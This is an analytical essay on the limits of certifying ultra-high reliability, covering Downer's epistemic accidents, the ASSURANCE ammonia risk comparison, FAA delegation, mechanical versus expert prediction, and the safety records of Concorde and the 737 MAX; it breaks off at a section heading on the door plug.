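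The same reasoning applies to judgements of relevance. Suppose that certifying a system involves 200 decisions that some difference between the test and real use does not matter, and that engineers get each decision right 999 times in 1,000. The chance that they get all 200 right is about 82%. If one mistake in a hundred hides a flaw that causes a disaster every 100,000 hours, and the rest are harmless, the mistakes add an average of 20 disasters per billion hours, when the target is one. To reduce that contribution to one, the engineers could be wrong only once in 20,000 decisions. These numbers are invented, but anyone defending a one-in-a-billion figure would need to know the actual values.

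Finitism adds a reason to expect that better procedures will not remove all the error. Engineers can write a checklist of differences to consider, but they cannot show from the checklist itself that it is complete. The arithmetic remains a problem even for readers who find finitism unconvincing.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore off. Passengers in the front rows were left exposed, still strapped into their seats. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people on board, eight of them seriously injured.

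Engineers had believed that a 737 could not break up like this. They knew that repeated pressurisation weakens the metal skin and that tiny cracks can form around the rivet holes. But Boeing and the airlines thought that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections, so mechanics would find it in time. If they missed it, the skin was designed to limit the damage. Boeing had divided it into panels ten inches square, with straps around the edges to redirect a spreading crack. One panel would flap open and let the air out while the rest of the fuselage held. For extra safety, the design allowed for a 40-inch crack across two panels.

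Good evidence supported these beliefs. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the 737's design life, without producing any major cracks. It expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade flying through the cabin wall, so its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section. The skin flapped open as planned. When some 737s in service neared the end of their design life, Boeing acquired an old airframe and tested that too, and the results were again what its engineers had predicted.

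Unlike the fuselages Boeing's engineers had tested, the Aloha aircraft had flown routes in Hawaii, and some of its aluminium sheets had not bonded properly. It dated from 1969, when Boeing joined the sheets with a glue that came on refrigerated tape. Moisture gathered on the tape if it was too cold, and the glue began to set early if it was too warm. In Hawaii's warm, salty air, water got between the poorly bonded sheets, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets. Small, almost invisible cracks formed in a row from one rivet to the next, then suddenly joined into a single crack of more than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

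Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* instead gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the separated sheets and the fatigue damage, with poor supervision by Aloha's managers as a contributing factor. The airline protested that it had complied with the FAA's requirements. But the aircraft had made more than 89,000 flights, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Explosive decompression of flight 243* (2016), and Boeing had designed the type for 75,000. The industry already knew that faults in some early 737 fuselages led to cracking. At least part of the accident therefore looks like an ordinary failure to deal with a known problem.

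Downer's reading is more convincing for the straps than for the inspections. Boeing had added the straps to protect the aircraft if an inspection failed, so poor maintenance cannot fully explain why the straps did not work. The number of flights cannot fully explain it either, since Boeing's test had gone far beyond 89,000 cycles, but the test had left out nineteen years of ageing, the salt water and the bad glue.

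Downer accepts that people can interpret the accident differently and says he uses it to illustrate his argument rather than to prove it. He also recognises that a company could call its own negligence an epistemic accident to escape blame, and he has no simple rule for telling the two apart. A belief that was reasonable when engineers designed a plant may become unreasonable later. He suggests the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster was partly an epistemic accident, because the designers used the best seismology of their day to estimate the largest possible tsunami. But he admits this case is weaker if the operators should have rebuilt the defences as the science changed.

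The category has limits. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the blowout to a simple, preventable mistake in manufacturing or maintenance.

### How this differs from a normal accident

The American sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters are unavoidable, but for a different reason. In a normal accident, several small faults combine in a way that nobody foresaw. His main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Downer's summary, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that supplied cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves happened to be closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have warned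 the operators. A relief valve then failed, and a faulty indicator light wrongly showed that it had worked.

Valves often stick and lights often fail, so none of these faults would have worried anyone by itself. Perrow thought such combinations were most likely in systems that are both complex, with many parts that affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in such systems, though not common.

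Aloha 243 does not fit this description, because one major part failed from a familiar cause, metal fatigue. Perrow classed such accidents as component failures and thought sufficiently careful engineering could prevent them. Downer disagrees, because careful engineers can still work from a false belief about a single component.

An accident caused by a mistaken belief about a design is more likely to recur than one caused by a chance combination of faults. Three Mile Island could run unchanged for thousands of years without repeating the same combination of faults, and the accident taught engineers little about valves. But if the Aloha aircraft had not failed that day, another old 737 would probably have failed in a similar way, since the mistaken belief applied to every aircraft of the type. In 1954 metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within about four months. Investigators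 could not work out the cause of the first crash in time to prevent the second.

Epistemic accidents are also more likely in new designs. Engineers have decades of experience with how aluminium panels age, and the failure in Hawaii still surprised them. They have much less experience with panels made of a new composite material. Perrow's theory gives no reason to distrust such a panel, because it is simple in his sense and not tightly coupled.

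### "Most of our stuff works"

Some historians of engineering think arguments like Downer's apply the wrong standard to engineers. Walter Vincenti argued in 1990 that engineers want useful knowledge, and that philosophers' puzzles about truth rarely hinder them. Edward Constant made much the same point in 1999, observing that "most of our stuff works most of the time."

Downer concedes much of this. Engineers have built pocket computers and rockets that land themselves on floating barges without first solving the problem of relevance. He replies that ultra-high reliability is a different kind of goal because it is a claim about certainty. An engineer can build a useful bridge while unsure of many things, but it would make little sense to be "modestly" sure that a meltdown is extraordinarily unlikely. Small doubts about a test matter a great deal when the claim leaves almost no room for error.

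This succeeds as a reply to Constant. A machine that broke down every thousand hours would still work most of the time, but its failure rate would be a million times the one-in-a-billion target. Everyday experience of machines that work is evidence for roughly the thousand-hour level of reliability.

Any doubt about a very low failure rate has to be included in the final figure, where even a small chance of a much higher rate can outweigh everything else. This is true even if, as a defender of the calculations could argue, a probability already expresses doubt, so there is nothing odd about being fairly confident in a very low rate.

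Downer also makes the stronger but less convincing claim that ultra-reliable machines should be as hard to build as they are to verify, because designers and assessors both have to find a system's weaknesses. But a designer can sometimes protect a machine against a weakness without knowing about it, for example by making a part much stronger than the calculations require. The Aloha aircraft stayed in the air after losing far more of its skin than its designers had allowed for. Certifying a failure rate is harder, because the figure has to cover the weaknesses that nobody has found. A machine may therefore be extremely reliable even though no test or model could have shown it in advance.

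Vincenti's point about usefulness also applies to the tests. If an engine throws its blades through the casing after ingesting one chicken, the FAA can reject it without knowing whether a cormorant would have caused the same failure.

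## How much expert judgement remains behind the rules

Engineers who test a jet engine have to decide which differences between the test and real flight matter. Analysts who assess a whole plant on paper make similar decisions, most of them before they calculate any probabilities. They decide where the plant ends, what counts as a failure, which accidents to include, which failure records apply and when to stop looking. The rules of probability do not settle any of these questions, and different answers can change a result by a factor of thousands.

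A European project called ASSURANCE makes these choices unusually easy to see, because seven teams made them separately for the same plant. Between 1998 and 2001, the teams, which came from companies, research institutes, a university and a government safety agency, analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) reported the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. Ammonia is poisonous, and a large leak could drift over people living nearby.

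### Choices made before the arithmetic

A risk figure depends on how much of the plant it covers. The teams had to estimate how often the eight-inch pipe feeding the store would leak badly. One team counted ten metres of pipe, another counted fifty, and the rest counted between 850 and 1,000. Several teams used a rate of about one break a year for every ten million metres of pipe. At that rate, ten metres would break once in a million years and a thousand metres once in ten thousand years. A report could give either number as the yearly frequency of a leak from the feeding pipe, and a reader could not tell from it how much pipe the team had counted.

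Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure. All the teams considered a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, which stood inside a concrete wall. Some took this to mean that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete held, so that ammonia could only evaporate through the damaged roof, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. The teams then calculated how far away the gas would still be concentrated enough to kill about 1% of the people who breathed it for half an hour. A summary table would list all of these accidents under the same name, but the calculated distances ran from 250 metres to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues name the differing definitions as the main reason.

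No team could calculate every conceivable accident, so each made a list and cut it down. Most dropped the accidents with the mildest consequences, however likely they were, and then those with slightly worse consequences and very low frequencies. This is sensible, but a dropped accident adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible. The cuts did little harm in this exercise because every team found the most important accidents. However, comparing the lists could not have revealed an accident that all seven teams had overlooked.

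Choosing the data required judgement even when teams used the same source. For the refrigerated tank, two teams took failure rates from the same source, but one chose one failure in two million years and the other one in a hundred million, because they disagreed about which entry best described the tank. The result of such a calculation does not show which rates the analyst rejected.

Finally, someone has to decide how detailed the assessment should be. Two of the teams only looked up a general failure rate for each type of equipment, while others broke failures down into causes such as corrosion, excess pressure and collisions. The project as a whole did not study human error or management in detail. The level of detail often depends on time and money. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one team in an earlier exercise planned to run its software twice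 to produce the same kind of risk map, first quickly with the default settings and then with more of the data prepared by hand.

Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts write down these choices so that the authorities can check them, but admit that a complete list is hard to produce.

### How far the teams disagreed

If mechanical objectivity worked as claimed, competent teams with the same information would have reached roughly the same numbers. The organisers gave every team the same documents, arranged one visit to the plant and circulated the answers to everyone's questions. The teams then used their own methods. Six calculated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

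The frequencies differed by a factor of up to about 25,000. The organisers suspected that some of the difference came from misunderstandings about the plant, so they asked the teams to repeat the calculations with common assumptions. Every team now used ten metres of pipe, the same number of deliveries and the same hours of operation. The table lists five of the accidents.

| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest divided by lowest | With common assumptions, per year | Highest divided by lowest |
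|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Eight-inch feeding pipe leaks badly | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
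| Truck's tank bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

The ten-inch pipe is the strongest example in favour of common rules. One team had assumed that the pipe carried ammonia for 20 hours a year and another had assumed 8,000 hours. Once they agreed on this figure and on the pipe's length, most of the disagreement disappeared. In a real assessment the analysts could have asked the plant's staff, and Lauridsen and colleagues accept that disagreements of this kind are partly due to the design of the exercise.

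The study describes the remaining spread as basically a factor of ten to a hundred, except for the truck's unloading arm. This slightly understates the spread, since the study's own figures for the ship's unloading arm still differ by a factor of 615, and the range for the truck's tank widened because one team raised its estimate more than six hundredfold.

The disagreement over the truck's unloading arm is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. One team considered four possible causes of an accident: the arm could break, the truck could move by accident, a flange could be defective, or somebody could connect the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first cause. The team had to guess the other three, and those guesses largely determined its estimate of about one accident in 500 years. Without that estimate, the highest and lowest figures would have differed by a factor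 of only 40.

The outlying estimate could be closer to the truth than the others. A truck driving off while still attached to a hose is a plausible accident, and the other teams may have agreed more closely because they relied on data that covered fewer causes. But the outlying team may also have been far too pessimistic. Nobody in the exercise knew the true frequency, so the comparison can show that at least some of the teams were badly wrong, but not which ones.

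The differences between the teams' estimates of the consequences also mattered, because planners use such estimates to decide where people may live. One team estimated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the gas could kill people up to 570 metres away, while another team estimated 3,800 metres. Part of the disagreement about consequences came from gaps in the science. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, some dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%.

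Researchers can reduce that sort of ignorance with experiments. In the exercise *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (2021 to 2024), 21 teams compared their models of how escaping ammonia spreads with measurements from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Such a comparison can show that a gas cloud model is wrong, but there is no similar trial for the claim that a tank will burst once in two million years.

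The teams' work was still useful despite their disagreement. The six that calculated frequencies broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. Five of them produced comparable maps of the zone in which a permanent resident would have at least a one-in-a-million yearly chance of being killed, and its average radius varied only from 820 to 1,676 metres. All six also concluded that the risk to the surrounding population was intolerable by the Dutch standard, although the organisers had made this conclusion easier to reach by inventing an unrealistically dense population near the plant. An owner deciding which pipe to replace, or a planner with a clear-cut case, could have relied on any of the six, but a planner who needed to know whether a particular risk was above or below one in a million might have received a different answer from each team.

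The seventh team ranked accidents by counting barriers, which is about as mechanical as a method can be but treats weak and strong barriers alike. Its ranking was nearly the reverse of the others'. It put the bursting of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because a single event could cause it, while the other six teams all ranked it as the least likely. It put the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, although most of the others ranked it at or near the top.

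Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, describe an earlier European comparison, from 1988 to 1990, in which eleven teams also reached very different results. Its organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, so the ASSURANCE project went through the analysis step by step. Lauridsen and colleagues cite a still earlier exercise on system reliability, in which the error ranges teams gave for their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams. A team's error range therefore seems to be a poor guide to what another competent team would have estimated, presumably because each team works out its range after making its own basic choices.

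These exercises are old, and regulators could respond by prescribing more of the choices. The second round of ASSURANCE suggests that this would bring the numbers closer together, but somebody would still have to choose the prescribed values.

### Who checks a new airliner

The FAA is responsible for deciding whether such judgements about aircraft are good enough. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) found that when the agency certifies new designs, the manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking.

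The FAA appoints experienced engineers at companies such as Boeing as its representatives. They typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. The company pays them, but they act for the regulator when they oversee tests and review calculations. Congress first authorised such an arrangement in the 1920s. In 1980 there were about three representatives for each member of the FAA's own certification staff, and by 1992 there were 11. In 1993 congressional auditors concluded that the FAA was delegating 90–95% of its regulatory activities. Downer's figures end in 2004, so they do not describe the present system in detail.

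Downer thinks there is a deeper reason than the obvious one, a shortage of staff at the FAA, and that more money would not remove it. Much of what an engineer knows about a machine comes from working on it, and the engineer could not write all of it down for an inspector. Even the bird tests require this knowledge. The birds are supposed to hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, and somebody who knows the engine has to decide where that is and which kind of damage matters. Depending on the design, the most vulnerable point could be the front edge of a blade, its root or its tip, and the damage could come from stress, bending or twisting.

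An internal review in 1989 supports this explanation over a simple lack of staff. It found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification work on the 747-400's new flight management system because its own people did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. The branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75–95% of test plans, while those working on more familiar areas, such as the aircraft's structure, delegated less. We would expect this difference if the FAA were short of knowledge. The evidence is not conclusive, since a regulator with a larger budget could presumably have hired more software engineers.

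An FAA official who cannot judge a computer system directly can still ask whether the person vouching for it is competent and honest. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. The official learns which engineers their colleagues respect, which teams have a poor reputation, and whether somebody important has doubts about a design. Much of this information is gossip, and an engineer told Downer that deciding whom to trust was "a totally social question". In 1998 the National Research Council, an American advisory body, recommended that the FAA concentrate more on the qualifications and integrity of design organisations than on looking for problems in particular designs.

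Other industries work in a similar way. A British defence regulator said in an interview that one organisation could have some groups he would not trust to program a fruit machine and others that were perfectly all right for safety-critical work. An oil industry regulator described asking contractors to consult the regulator before replacing key people.

Downer sometimes overstates his conclusion, as when he writes that the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft "in lieu of" the aircraft. The representatives still test real engines, and an engine that catches fire after ingesting a bird fails even if its designer has a good reputation. It would be more accurate to say that the FAA judges both the people and the aircraft, and that it often relies on its judgement of the people to judge the aircraft.

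The public hears little about this. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the head of the FAA told a Senate inquiry that when his agency called an airline safe, there was "no gray area". Downer thinks regulators talk like this because people would trust a certificate less if they knew how much it relied on the manufacturer's judgement. He also sees a drawback, since citizens who cannot assess a turbine blade could still have a useful opinion about whether Boeing's interests match their own.

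Critics have long called the arrangement a conflict of interest, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 greatly strengthened their complaint. Defenders of the arrangement reply that crashes badly hurt a manufacturer's business. In the 1970s and 1980s, a series of accidents damaged the reputation of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, perhaps unfairly. Airlines cancelled their options to buy it, few bought its successor, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer may stake its whole future on a new aircraft, and an engineer who helped to design a system is not its most impartial judge. Certification would also serve little purpose if self-interest were enough to ensure safety.

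He nevertheless sees no real alternative to relying on the manufacturers' knowledge, and most official reviews have agreed. If so, certification would still depend on expert judgement under a rule against delegation, but the judgement would come from people who know less about the aircraft.

### When simple rules beat experts

Defenders of formal methods can accept all of this and still argue that the remedy is more rules, and they have impressive evidence. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies that compared two ways of predicting what people would do, such as whether a prisoner would commit another crime after release. Either an experienced professional considered the case and formed an opinion, or somebody put a few facts about the person into a formula or table. The formulas were often very simple, but they generally did as well as the professionals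 or better.

Later research has mostly confirmed this. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the professional's judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on how the data were analysed, and the professionals were substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two methods did about equally well.

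An average advantage of 10% is modest, but a formula is also cheaper and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. These results count against the view that engineers should trust their instincts because risk assessments contain hidden judgements. They also strengthen Porter's political case for rules, since a fixed formula that treats everyone alike need not be less accurate than an official's discretion.

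Meehl recognised that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema nearly every Friday, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. In practice, people who may overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and they often make the predictions worse. But the volcanic ash that stopped all four of the 747's engines was a real exception.

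The studies also compare judgement with rules on only one task. Grove and Meehl start with a given set of data about a person or group and ask whether a human or an equation combines it better. In a risk assessment, hardly anyone disputes how the data are combined. The ammonia teams disagreed mainly about what to put into the calculation: how much pipe to include, which failure rate to use and what kind of rupture to assume. A formula for combining data cannot make those choices, and evidence that formulas combine data well does not show that analysts chose the right inputs.

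The formulas gained their reputation through checks against known outcomes. Researchers could look up which prisoners had committed another crime, or which patients had recovered, and count the mistakes. They could then discard formulas that performed badly and improve the better ones. Whether the ammonia teams could have done the same depends on the kind of accident.

For the ship's unloading arm, the highest estimate in the second round was one failure in 125 years. By the 3/r rule, 375 years of failure-free operation would be enough to reject that figure with 95% confidence, and a hundred similar terminals could accumulate those years in less than four. For the refrigerated tank, the highest estimate was one rupture in two million years. Rejecting it would take six million failure-free years, or 600 years with ten thousand similar tanks. The lowest estimate was fifty times smaller, so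 an engineer could work with such tanks for a whole career without learning which team was closer.

Even outcomes much more common than a burst tank can be difficult to predict. Large and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients* examined how well risk categories identify the patients who later die by suicide. The odds of suicide were nearly five times as high among patients in the high-risk category as among the others, and the predictions had not improved over time. If, to take an invented figure, one in a thousand lower-risk patients died by suicide, then only about five in a thousand high-risk patients would. The study did not test whether doctors would do better without such categories. But suicides are frequent enough that researchers could count them and find out how limited the categories were, whereas a regulator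 cannot check a figure for the refrigerated tank in the same way.

The research on prediction therefore strongly supports rules where failures are fairly common and the outcomes are recorded. This includes many engineering decisions, such as how often to replace a pump or which component to inspect first. The research gives much weaker support to a calculated figure for an accident that may never have happened.

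None of this favours unaided experts. They lack feedback about rare disasters too, so they have little chance to correct their instincts. The ammonia teams disagreed most where one team had no data and had to guess. The exercise did not include a panel of experienced engineers estimating the same frequencies without a model, so it cannot show how they would have compared. But there is no obvious reason to expect their estimates to be closer together or closer to the truth.

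The formal method also allowed the organisers to find out why the teams disagreed. They could trace a twenty-thousandfold difference to different assumptions about the length of a pipe and the number of hours it was in use. If two engineers had only given their opinions of how dangerous the pipe was, they might have argued for a long time before discovering that they had different pieces of pipe in mind.

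## Why predictions about jetliners have come true

Unlike the teams that analysed the ammonia store, who could not find out whose failure rates were right, aviation regulators can check theirs. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for most of the day, over decades, and investigators count the crashes. The counts mostly support the regulators' claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is surprising if tests and models cannot support it. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. He cites an estimate that someone who took one random airline flight a day would have to do so for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

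### What the record confirms

A rough calculation suggests that jetliners have met the FAA's target for system faults. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Boeing counted 72 fatal accidents among the world's commercial jets from 2005 to 2014, or 0.32 per million departures. If the average flight lasted two hours, there was one fatal accident in about six million hours from all causes, including pilot error and bad weather. With a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, the FAA's limit allows a total of one accident in ten million hours from system faults. The jets therefore met that limit unless system faults caused more than about 60% of the fatal accidents, far above the 10% that British regulators had estimated in the 1960s.

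The record is too short to confirm the figure for any particular system. Assuming two hours a flight, the world's jets flew about 450 million hours in those ten years. By the 3/r rule, supporting one such figure with 95% confidence would take the whole fleet nearly 70 years at that pace, without a single failure of the kind in question. Service data mainly test the sum of the billion-hour claims, though Downer writes as if they can test each one. One of the hundred figures could be ten times too optimistic and the accident statistics would hardly change.

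The paradox remains, because even the sum is far too low a rate for tests to demonstrate. Supporting a rate of one in ten million hours takes 30 million trouble-free hours, and no manufacturer flies a new design for nearly that long before selling it.

### Experience in place of calculation

Downer's explanation is that regulators get their confidence from past performance rather than from tests and models, despite what the paperwork suggests. The FAA looks at how earlier airliners have performed, satisfies itself that the changes in the new one will not make it worse, and expects it to be about as reliable as its predecessors. An army assesses a rifle in much the same way, by counting how often it has failed.

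This method relies on service experience, the record of how a technology has performed in real use. It also relies on design stability, the practice of changing a design so little that earlier service experience still applies. Airliners have plenty of both. Most of them look alike to an untrained eye, and Downer thinks manufacturers spent almost seventy years refining the same basic design. The conditions of use also have to stay similar. When American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, much of the reliability data for their rifles lost its value, partly because the climate was so humid.

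Service experience and design stability are enough to predict accurately how often an airliner will crash, but the predicted rate may be high. If an airliner crashes once in every 100,000 flights and its maker brings out a nearly identical successor, a regulator could correctly predict that the successor will crash about as often. To make it safer, engineers also have to repeatedly investigate failures and correct the design in response. Downer, following Edward Constant, calls this recursive practice.

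The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows why recursive practice needs the other two. Its makers had tested the cabin under pressure, but the tests differed from real flying in important ways and did not reveal the weakness. According to Downer, the crashes showed that the metal was cracking at the corners of the rectangular windows, which is why airliners now have oval ones. (He dates the losses to 1953 and 1954, but both fatigue break-ups came in 1954.) Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* describes the square windows as "originally a stunning design innovation". The cracks took many flights to grow, so the weakness appeared only in service. The lesson stayed useful because later airliners still had pressurised metal cabins with windows. If manufacturers had switched to a very different structure, they would have had to discover its weak points from the beginning.

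Such lessons have accumulated for a long time. In *Book Review*, an assessment of Carl Macrae's study of airline near misses, Downer (2017) notes that 1929 had 51 fatal commercial crashes, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. Boeing collects what it has learned in *Design Objectives and Criteria*, a volume its engineers use when they start planning a new jetliner.

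The better recursive practice works, the fewer accidents investigators have to learn from. By 2016 scheduled airlines in the United States had gone six years without a fatality, so investigators have to study near misses as well. Some are obvious, as when the pilot of a 747 misjudged a landing in fog in 1989 and cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet. But an air traffic controller who almost confuses two call signs may never learn how close the aircraft came to disaster.

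### How small a change has to be

Airliner manufacturers adopted fly-by-wire controls and composites only after air forces had used them for decades. Fly-by-wire controls send the pilot's commands to the wings and tail as electrical signals, and composites, such as plastic reinforced with carbon fibre, replace some of the metal. Both save weight and therefore fuel, so manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to adopt them quickly. Downer says that air forces accept much more risk for a small advantage in combat, and so run an unofficial test programme for civil aviation.

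Military experience cannot fully explain why predictions about jetliners have come true. By Downer's own account, military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners. Their record can reveal some of the ways a composite wing fails, but it can hardly show that such a wing fails less than once in a billion hours. Tests and generous safety margins presumably also help explain why the predictions have held.

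It is also hard to say in advance whether a change is small enough. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer takes this as a sign of how conservative the engineers are, since other industries would not call a material radical after decades of military use. He may be right, but unless somebody can classify a change before the aircraft enters service, people will be tempted to call the successful changes modest and the disastrous ones radical, and then no accident record could be evidence against the theory.

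As with a flawed safety analysis, even a small chance of misjudging a change matters. If earlier service supports a rate of one systems accident every ten million hours, a 1% chance that a modification causes one every 100,000 hours doubles the expected rate. A regulator who relies on service experience still has to decide which differences are relevant, much like the engineers who fire birds into engines, but there are far fewer differences to judge when the design is familiar.

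### Concorde and the trouble with a single crash

Downer's main example of a jetliner that abandoned the standard design is Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at more than twice the speed of other jetliners. That speed required an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Concorde had one fatal accident, the crash of Air France Flight 4590 near Paris in July 2000, but it made only about 50,000 flights, so Downer calls it an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. He concludes that the regulators were wrong about its safety and should have refused to approve it.

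One accident in 50,000 flights is a rate of 20 per million, but a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. If crashes happen at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 111 per million flights. The number of flights is also uncertain. British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde* gives just under 50,000 for that airline's own Concordes, which leaves out Air France's. *AirDisaster Statistics*, on the website AirDisaster.com, gives 80,000 for all Concordes. The site's undated figures for two conventional airliners show how much more certain the rates become with more flights and accidents.

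| Aircraft | Fatal accidents | Flights | Accidents per million flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (Downer's count) | 1 | 50,000 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| Concorde (AirDisaster.com) | 1 | 80,000 | 12.5 | 0.3 to 70 |
| Boeing 747 (AirDisaster.com) | 24 | 14.8 million | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| Boeing 737 (AirDisaster.com) | 47 | 76 million | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Both of Concorde's intervals include the 737's rate, so the record does not rule out that Concorde was equally safe. The record is still evidence against equal safety, since an aircraft with the 737's rate would have had only about a one-in-twenty chance of a fatal accident in 80,000 flights. But Concorde would be a much less popular example if it had not crashed. Its passenger safety record was perfect until the accident, but with so few flights, that record could rule out only a rate above about 40 per million flights.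 AirSafe Journal also questioned whether Concorde's rate was a fair measure of the risk.

Downer has good reason to say that Concorde does not prove that a radical design can be ultra-reliable, because it flew too little. For the same reason, he cannot use its accident rate to show that it was much less safe than other airliners. The circumstances of the crash are somewhat better evidence of that. According to Harvard Magazine, a titanium strip on the runway set off the chain of failures. In the preceding years, Concorde had suffered tyre damage about thirty times as often as subsonic airliners, and such damage is common enough to give a meaningful comparison. Downer adds that the aircraft housed its engines in pairs, which regulations forbid on other jetliners, and that this contributed to the accident.

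His comparison figure for the 737 looks wrong. The manuscript of his paper gives that aircraft 232 million flights during Concorde's years of service, about three times the 76 million that AirDisaster.com counted. He may have used flight hours by mistake, but then the average flight would have lasted about three hours, which is long for a short-haul airliner, so the two sources may also cover different periods. His argument does not depend on the larger figure, since even 76 million flights is roughly a thousand times Concorde's total.

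### The 737 MAX

In August 2011 Boeing decided to upgrade the 737 again because it needed a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus. *Boeing 737 Max*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes the decision as "eschewing new innovation". The 737 MAX therefore appeared to exemplify design stability. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board.

The new engines were larger than the old ones and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when sensor readings indicated it was too high. According to Communications of the ACM, the purpose was to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. In both accidents MCAS responded to false readings, and the pilots could not regain control. Ladkin (2020), in *FAA chief '100% confident'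 of 737 MAX safety as flights to resume*, rejects the common belief that the MAX was aerodynamically unstable without MCAS, and says Boeing introduced it to meet a certification requirement that the force on the pilot's control column must increase as the nose rises. If so, Boeing created the hazard while trying to comply with a safety rule.

The 737 MAX's two crashes are stronger evidence than Concorde's one, though two is also a small sample. Naked Capitalism's *Ship the Airplane* (2020), citing the website airsafe.com, gives the MAX 3.08 fatal crashes per million flights and the rest of the 737 family 0.23. The 95% interval for the MAX is about 0.4 to 11, so even the low end is above the rate for the rest of the family. An aircraft as safe as the earlier 737s would have had about a 1% chance of two or more fatal crashes in so few flights.

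The crashes support Downer's view that a long service record can mislead people once the design changes. They also show that design stability is hard to use as a guide, because Boeing could present the MAX as a familiar aircraft. IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* attributes the crashes to design shortcuts intended to make a new aeroplane seem like an old one. A manufacturer that benefits from a good service record has an incentive to make changes look smaller than they are.

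In his essay on the door plug, Downer says the crashes were "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings", so he does not treat them as an unavoidable result of the limits of testing. The aviation journalist William Langewiesche, quoted in New York Journal of Books' *Boeing 737*, considers the pilots' mistakes decisive and calls the accidents "a textbook failure of airmanship". But even if better pilots would have saved both aircraft, the design depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond, and two crews in five months did not respond that way.

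### The door plug

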